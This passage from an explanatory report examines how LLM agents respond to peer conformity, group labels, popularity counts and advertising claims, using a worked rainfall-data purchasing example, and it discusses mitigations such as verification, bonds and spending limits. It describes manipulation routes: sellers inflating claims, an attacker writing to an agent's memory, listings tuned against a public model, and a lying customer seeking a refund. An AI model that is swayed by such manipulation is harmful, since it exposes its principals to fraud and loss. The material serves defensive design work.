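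The prompt described the record in a phrase, without giving the number of past cases or any way to verify it. The experiment therefore shows that these models respond to a claim about reliability, but it doesn't show that they can work out reliability from a history of deals. A dishonest seller could exploit this by describing its own record as strong.

Models also gave more weight to text presented as their own. When the researchers labelled a peer's response as the model's own earlier answer, without changing the text, the odds in its favour rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. An attacker that could write to the memory of the cooperative's agent might therefore have more influence than one that posed as a respected reviewer.

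### Group labels

An agent may also react to whether its peers belong to its own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models answered nine sets of questions after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then divided the participants by an arbitrary colour, by whether they were AI or human, or by model family.

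The same study tested whether one peer with the right answer, an "ally", would reduce conformity. In Asch's work with people, a single ally reduced it from about 32% to 5.5%. The table averages the models' results over the three kinds of group.

| | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority from the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
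| Wrong majority from the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Conformity was highest when the majority came from the model's own group and the correct ally came from the other group. The models may have moved towards answers from their own group and away from answers from the other one, which would explain most of the results in the table. If so, an outsider who gives the right answer could make the models less likely to choose that answer.

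Meaningless colours had some of the largest effects. Conformity fell to 4.2% when all the wrong peers had the other colour, and to 6.9% when they came from another model family. The second drop is unhelpful to a buying agent that wants independent evidence, because models from other families are, if anything, slightly less likely to share its mistakes. The agent therefore has no reason to discount their agreement.

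Labelling peers as safety-aligned changed overall conformity but did not remove the group effects. Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to 6.7% when peers had no labels, and most of the group effects were no longer statistically significant.

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers made up the cue, and the model lost nothing by believing it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that results can change when agents have something to lose. Agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. When they could not keep any points for themselves, the typical gap in favour of their own group was about 6 points among the 12 models most affected by the group label. When they could keep some, it fell to about 2. Part of this drop occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give away, but in the case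 Chen examined most closely, the gap shrank by more than that would explain.

Agents that had watched ten rounds of play gave much more weight to what they had seen. This history added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

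Chen's study includes newer models than most of the others. The label alone had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5, which usually split the points equally. Results from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters may therefore overstate how readily a current agent would respond to a label alone. But Chen measured generosity with points that have no value outside the game. A model that splits points equally might also still accept a false rainfall reading from its own group.

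### Popularity counts and sellers' praise

In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) put 558 agents, all running the same small Qwen model, on a simulation of the Chinese social network Weibo. Each time an agent became active, it saw 7 to 33 posts with their like and reshare counts, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

Agents were much more likely to respond to posts with high counts. In the baseline condition, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count was associated with about 100 times higher odds of a response. However, the researchers let the counts develop during the simulation instead of assigning them at random. A post that appealed to this model would have attracted likes both early and late, so the result does not show how much the counts themselves mattered. The song experiment with language models, which compared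 hidden and visible counts, is better evidence that counts influence choices.

Peng and colleagues randomly varied what they told the agents about typical behaviour. When they told agents that about 90% of responses were reposts, reposts made up 62% to 83% of the predicted responses, compared with less than 2% when they described no norm. The agents may have treated this statement as an instruction, since it appeared in their system prompt, where operators normally put instructions.

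A seller can also just claim to be popular. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested how such claims affect an agent's choice between two software tools. In the main experiments, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini read a request and two listings and had to call one tool. Each pair appeared in both orders. The listings were equivalent except that one could include a claim of popularity, a superlative, an appeal to unnamed authorities, a promise about results, or all four.

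| Addition to the listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of popularity | +18 points | +16 points |
| Superlative, such as "world-class" | +31 points | +39 points |
| Appeal to authority | +7 points | +24 points |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 points | +43 points |

The combined praise also worked on new types of tool, but no single kind of praise had a reliable effect on them after correction for multiple tests. Anyone can write these phrases, so they are almost no evidence of quality, yet a superlative increased a tool's chances about as much as a specification the buyer could check.

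Praise sometimes led the agent to a tool that could not do the job. When one tool's numerical limit was too low, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file, nano chose that tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. A sales pitch might therefore persuade the cooperative's agent to choose a seller with too few gauges, but probably not one that covers the wrong valley.

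Listing order had an even larger effect. When the two listings were identical, the tool listed first led by about 72 points. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead preferred the tool listed second, and no single kind of praise affected its choices much.

Changing the listings helped more than warning the models. When the registry showed limits in separate fields and omitted the sales text, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. In the exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, while a warning in the system prompt changed the behaviour of only one model.

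### Resistance and receptivity

Telling a model to ignore its peers would prevent some mistakes but preserve others that its peers could have corrected. Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects, using resistance for the share of right answers a model keeps when unanimous peers are wrong, and receptivity for the share of wrong answers it corrects when unanimous peers are right. They tested four published methods and two of their own.

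Whether a method improves accuracy depends on the peers. Take the questions where the model and its peers disagree and one side is right, and let *w* be the share of these on which the peers are wrong. If a method raises resistance by *r* points and lowers receptivity by *c* points, accuracy on these questions changes by

*w* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *c*

This is positive only if *w* exceeds *c*/(*r* + *c*). The last column of the table applies this formula to the MMLU results.

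| Method | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity | Helps if peers are wrong in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% of disagreements |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | Any share |

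The first five methods require an immediate answer, and all of them make the model less likely to follow correct peers as well as wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this by telling the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. It failed because a model with no other evidence can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one. Devil's Advocate, which adds a dissenter who gives a different wrong answer, helped little, while a dissenter with the right answer reduced conformity by 7.5 points.

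Reasoning was the exception, raising both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, though the small average gains were not statistically significant. It clearly helped in subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall, and on GPQA and SimpleQA it raised one measure and lowered the other, like the rest. The researchers divided the subjects into these two groups after noticing the pattern, but an independent rater who knew only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

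Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their smaller models. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, reasoning step by step reduced harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections. A final request to reconsider reduced harmful revisions to 41.2%, but it also reduced beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers unanimously gave the right answer.

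### Filtering revisions afterwards

A system could instead let its agents revise freely and then undo the harmful changes. Hu (2026) explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why this is difficult. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so filtering out harmful revisions requires identifying which original answers were right. A model that could do that reliably would not have needed its peers.

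Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence, output probabilities and internal activations predict whether its first answer was right. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 64% and 89%. One filter blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but also most of the beneficial ones.

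The models' explanations didn't help, since a classifier that read a model's reasons for changing its answer scored 46%, no better than guessing. Batra and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that much of the reasoning in a debate comes after the decision it appears to explain. They made agents that were about to change their answer respond before writing any reasoning. In Qwen, 65% of the changes had already happened by then, compared with 22% when the agent was reconsidering alone.

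Hu also adjusted the models' internal activations along a direction that tracks whether an answer is correct. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions increased or decreased together.

These results set a weaker limit on filters than they may seem to. Hu's models received only the number of peers who had chosen each answer and sometimes the peers' confidence, not their arguments or past accuracy. A filter that also used each peer's past accuracy could do better. Hu's definition also counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even a change to another wrong answer, which is common. In the study by Qu and colleagues, models changed 57% of their initially wrong answers to the wrong answer that all the peers gave.

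One practical improvement is to show agents when their peers disagree. Hu found that a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. If two of the six agents doubt the rainfall seller, the cooperative's agent should see their doubts rather than a summary that most reviewers approve.

Checking outside evidence is one way for a model to resist peers who are wrong while staying open to those who are right. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or using a tool would help even where reasoning does not, though they have not tested this. A reading from the cooperative's own gauge would show whether the six agents are right, which an instruction to stand firm cannot do.

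## Weighing the signals before a decision

Suppose two sellers offer the cooperative's agent the rainfall readings it needs. The figures here are illustrative. Provider A is very popular, with 2,300 genuine upvotes, but nobody has checked its readings. Provider B has few followers, but buyers have checked 40 of its jobs against their own gauges, and 38 went well. Seven in ten sellers are trustworthy, so the agent starts with a 70% probability that each provider is trustworthy, or odds of 2.33 to 1.

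Popularity like A's has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which raises the odds to 3.03, or about 75%.

Trustworthy sellers succeed in 98% of jobs and the others in 80%. Each success on B's record therefore multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.80 = 1.225, and each failure multiplies them by 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. The whole record has a ratio of

1.225³⁸ × 0.1² = 22.3

This raises the odds to 52, or about 98%.

A trustworthy seller would earn the cooperative $5 on average, and an untrustworthy one would cost it $100. The odds that a seller is trustworthy must therefore exceed 100/5 = 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, and only B meets that threshold. If bad readings would cost $1,000 instead, the odds must exceed 200 to 1, or about 99.5%, and neither seller qualifies.

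| | Unknown seller | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being trustworthy | 70% | 75% | 98% |
| Average result if the possible loss is $100 | −$26.50 | −$21.03 | +$3.02 |
| Average result if the possible loss is $1,000 | −$296.50 | −$244.17 | −$13.91 |
| Largest loss worth risking for a $5 gain | $12 | $15 | $261 |

The last row is the seller's odds multiplied by the gain. It turns a belief about a seller into a spending limit, which is easier to enforce than an instruction to be careful. The owner should set the gain and loss figures, because the agent may not know what a ruined crop would cost. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) treats such limits as a policy the owner delegates, such as requiring a minimum expected surplus or more evidence before accepting an offer.

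### Four policies on popularity

The cooperative could tell its agent to ignore popularity altogether. A's upvotes change neither decision in the table, and an agent that never sees them cannot follow a cascade. This is an advantage because language models often give visible counts too much weight. But the agent would also lose some true information. If bad readings cost only $13, buying from A would gain 54 cents on average, while buying from an unknown seller would lose 40 cents.

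Under a less strict policy, the agent uses popularity to choose which sellers to examine, but not which to buy from. If a popular seller turns out to be a fraud, the agent wastes a test instead of losing a crop. However, an unknown seller needs 11 verified successes in a row to pass the 95% threshold and A needs 10, so A's 2,300 upvotes save only one test. The policy also leaves unpopular sellers unexamined. In van de Rijt's experiments, false leads lasted longest when people saw only the options that earlier participants had picked. Examining a few sellers at random would reduce this problem.

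Treating popularity as weak evidence among other evidence follows from Bayes' rule, provided the agent knows the likelihood ratio, which nobody has measured for agents that sell services. Weak signals also add up quickly. Ten signals with a ratio of 1.3 each, such as upvotes, followers and downloads, have a combined ratio of 13.8 if they are independent, which would raise an unknown seller to 97% and past the threshold. If one advertising campaign produced all ten, the correct combined ratio is still about 1.3. An agent that follows this policy should group signals that probably share a cause and limit how much each group can contribute.

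The cooperative could instead rely on verification and bonds, which don't require it to judge the seller's character. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market with such a rule. Sellers put a deposit in escrow, which is larger if they claim high quality, and a buyer can challenge a claim for a fixed fee. If the claim is false, the buyer receives the seller's deposit, less the fee. Assuming that a failed challenge costs only the fee, when the fee is $2 and the deposit is $100, a buyer should challenge any claim it thinks is more than 2% likely to be false.

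Verification is especially useful when agents pass work along a chain. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. If checks catch half the errors and the agents correct them, this rises to 60%. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) finds the same pattern in its model, where reliability falls much more slowly along a chain when each step is checked.

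However, a check is only as reliable as the person or system performing it, and the same paper notes that language models vary in their reliability as judges. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) warns against treating a blockchain as a "capability oracle". Blockchain records can show that a seller made a commitment and received payment, but not that the seller can measure rain. The cooperative also cannot verify that a seller has kept the cooperative's harvest plans secret, so it still has to judge the seller's honesty or withhold the plans.

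For the $100 decision, A fails whether the agent ignores A's upvotes or gives them their proper weight. Being able to verify A's work matters much more.

### How B's record could mislead

B's 98% assumes that an untrustworthy seller could have matched the record only by luck. Let *s* be the chance that an untrustworthy seller would produce records just as good as a trustworthy one's. The record's likelihood ratio is then

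1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/22.3)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 40 buyers checked B's readings against one public feed, and that an untrustworthy B would copy that feed. Then *s* is 0.1 and the ratio falls to 7.1. More ratings of the same kind would add little, because they would hardly increase the effective number of sources.

If the record comes from small jobs, *s* could be much larger. Suppose half of the untrustworthy sellers are competent and deliver as promised until an order is worth stealing. Then *s* is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.9.

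A possible change of owner also weakens the record. If there is a 30% chance that B has changed hands since the 40 jobs, and a new owner is as likely to be trustworthy as any other seller, the probability that B is trustworthy is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 70%, or about 90%.

| | Probability that B is trustworthy | Passes if the possible loss is $100 | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record taken at face value | 98% | Yes | $261 |
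| Ratings may share a source | 94% | No | $83 |
| Owner may have changed | 90% | No | $43 |
| Record comes from small jobs | 82% | No | $22 |

Any one of these doubts is enough to reverse the decision. Even a 10% chance that B has a new owner would bring it down to the threshold. The agent should therefore find out who runs B now and what the 40 jobs were worth rather than collect another rating.

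### When no seller passes

If the cooperative could lose $1,000, even B at 98% is too risky. The cooperative can still use B if it gets better evidence or reduces the possible loss.

Testing provides better evidence. Seven more verified successes in a row would raise B's odds from 52:1 to 216:1, above the required 200:1. A single failure would reduce them to about 5:1. The tests are this informative only if B cannot tell them from ordinary orders and could gain by cheating on them.

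Splitting the job reduces the possible loss, but only if the agent checks each part before ordering the next. Ten parts at $100 each still put the original $1,000 at risk if the agent doesn't check the results until the end. If it stops at the first bad part, it never has more than $100 at risk, and B passes as before.

Under escrow, a third party holds the payment until the readings prove accurate. This protects the price of the data, which might be $8, but doesn't cover damage to the crop. A guarantee that pays the cooperative $750 for false readings would reduce its loss to $250. The odds would then need to exceed 50, and B narrowly meets that threshold. Like any bond, the guarantee has to be large enough to cover everyone who relies on it.

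The agent can also reduce its risk by using the readings only where a mistake would do little harm, such as deciding when to check a field. *AgentValve* enforces such limits across a whole network, but a single buyer can set its own.

### Newcomers and trial dealings

A seller with no record starts at 70% at best, since some apparent newcomers are old frauds with new names. If every agent requires 95% before buying, none will risk more than about $12 on an order from a newcomer. If the market has no orders that small, the newcomer can never build a record, however good its gauges are. B would then face no new competition and could raise its prices.

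Buyers would also all be exposed to the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents running the same model often make identical choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and only 117 jobs got through. If every farm's agent applies the same rule and chooses B, a fault in B's gauges will mislead all the farms in the valley on the same day.

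Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents authority in stages. An agent with little reputation works under mandatory oversight and a cap on transaction value, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. This lets newcomers enter the market, as long as buyers place small orders with them.

A trial can be worth the money. Suppose a newcomer charges $2 less per order than B, and an $11 trial would show whether it is trustworthy. If the newcomer has a 70% chance of passing, a cooperative that expects to place 30 orders would save 0.7 × $2 × 30 = $42 on average, well above the cost of the trial. A farm that expects to place five orders would save only $7, so it should not run the trial alone. But ten such farms would save $70 in total if one of them ran the trial and shared the result. A market could therefore refund part of the cost to buyers who test newcomers and publish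 the results.

### Once sellers know the rule

A signal's likelihood ratio can fall once buyers start to act on it. Suppose 65% of trustworthy sellers and 50% of untrustworthy ones are popular, a ratio of 1.3. When agents begin to favour popular sellers, sellers can make money by becoming popular. If three in ten of the unpopular untrustworthy sellers respond by winning genuine upvotes with jokes and giveaways, the popular share of untrustworthy sellers rises to 65% and the ratio falls to 1. If half of them do so, the ratio falls to 0.87, and popularity becomes weak evidence that a seller is untrustworthy.

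Trustworthy sellers may also try to attract followers, which could restore some of the difference. Both groups would then be spending money on popularity that could have gone into better gauges.

If the cooperative's agent runs a publicly available language model, a seller can also show the same model thousands of draft listings and publish the one it chooses most often. The seller knows exactly what level to reach if the agent follows a published rule with a fixed threshold.

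Verified jobs should lose their value as a signal more slowly, because the easiest way to deliver accurate readings is usually to own working gauges. But if the rule counts all jobs equally, sellers will collect successes on dry days, when there is nothing to measure. Surprise checks against the cooperative's own gauge remain the most reliable, since the seller cannot know which readings the agent will compare.

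The cooperative therefore has to keep re-estimating its ratios. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* lists what a useful record would contain, including the offer, how much of it the buyer verified, whether the buyer accepted, how the deal turned out and whom the buyer chose next. The record should include some trial orders with unpopular sellers, so that the agent can compare them with popular ones.

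### Whether models rely on partners in the right measure

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models can make decisions of this kind. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it or pay for a backup. The prompt states all the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every point, including the value of what the model would learn for later rounds.

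In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type, which means succeeding 90% of the time instead of 30%. If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, with good and bad equally likely, which lowers the probability to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%. Delegating the last job has an expected loss of 3.18, compared with 3.50 for a backup, so the model should delegate. If the first job fails, the probability is 35% after the change, and the backup is better. The result of the Y job should not affect the decision in either case.

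| | Decisions that were best | Scenarios with all three best | Needless tests bought, out of 32 | Chose to learn when it paid, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
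| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

Most models reacted to evidence in the right direction but often chose the wrong action. In one case, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner's success and buy a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet instead bought the performance contract after a success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure.

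Many models also paid for tests they did not need. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have saved nothing on later decisions, so they would not have been useful even if they had been free. The cooperative's agent would make a similar mistake if it paid for another check on B when no likely result could change the order.

Some models also overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, following one adviser cost slightly more in the first round than booking both advisers' routes (1.860 against 1.837), but it showed whether that adviser was right and cost less over three rounds (8.68 against 9.28). In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always made the best first choice when it could buy the information as an audit, but never when the information came from working with the partner. An agent like this might pay for inspections but pass up small trial orders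 that would teach it as much.

Giving the models the exact probabilities at each step helped little. On the 24 scenarios where Chu and Huang tried this, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but made three new errors, and Haiku corrected six but made five new errors. Some of the errors by DeepSeek and Qwen were answers that the scoring program could not parse, so their scores understate how well they judged. Each model attempted each scenario only once.

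GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a language model can calculate almost perfectly how much to rely on each source when it knows the rules. The cooperative's agent has to estimate the ratios itself, from sources that may lie. In an Anthropic test closer to the agent's situation, a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. As that rate increased, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

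In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one member favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Making agents more sceptical of everyone would help in the first test but hurt in the second. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the situation.

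### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Another agent's message would normally arrive in one of these two forms, so a popular seller's demand for payment in advance would have no more authority than an unknown seller's.

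The rule has exceptions. A user can delegate authority to a source, sometimes without saying so, as when a programmer asks for a new feature and expects the model to follow the project's instruction files. The model should follow such instructions if the user clearly intended it and the risk is low, but ask first if following them could cause serious side effects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 included small edits, but the notes list no change to these rules.

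OpenAI also tells its models to assess how trustworthy a tool and the party behind it are, since a reputable tool can still connect to an unreliable party. It leaves the method to the model's judgment but gives more specific rules on limiting damage. The model should prefer reversible actions, do trial runs before irreversible ones and stay within an agreed scope, which can include a maximum cost and a list of permitted tools. Any agent it delegates work to must stay within the same scope. The cooperative could use such a scope to enforce the limits of $15 for A and $261 for B. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

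Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes how it should behave. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) quotes the constitution as favouring "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Users can also choose whether each action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked, so the cooperative could let its agent read any seller's listing but require approval for payments above a limit. Claude stops to check with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

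In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) warns that the operator of a remote tool can change what it does after a user has approved it, and that the agent cannot detect the change. A tool installed on the user's machine stays at a version the user can inspect. B's readings come from a remote service, so the cooperative's approval of B should expire unless new checks renew it. Anthropic adds that the amount of protection should depend on what an agent can reach.

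Limits enforced by ordinary software still work when the model makes a mistake. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* gives the example of a customer who lies to an agent, or threatens harm, to get a refund, while a separate system caps the refunds the agent can give. A payment system that blocks payments to A above $15 would protect the cooperative in the same way, even if its agent had concluded from 2,300 upvotes that A deserved more.
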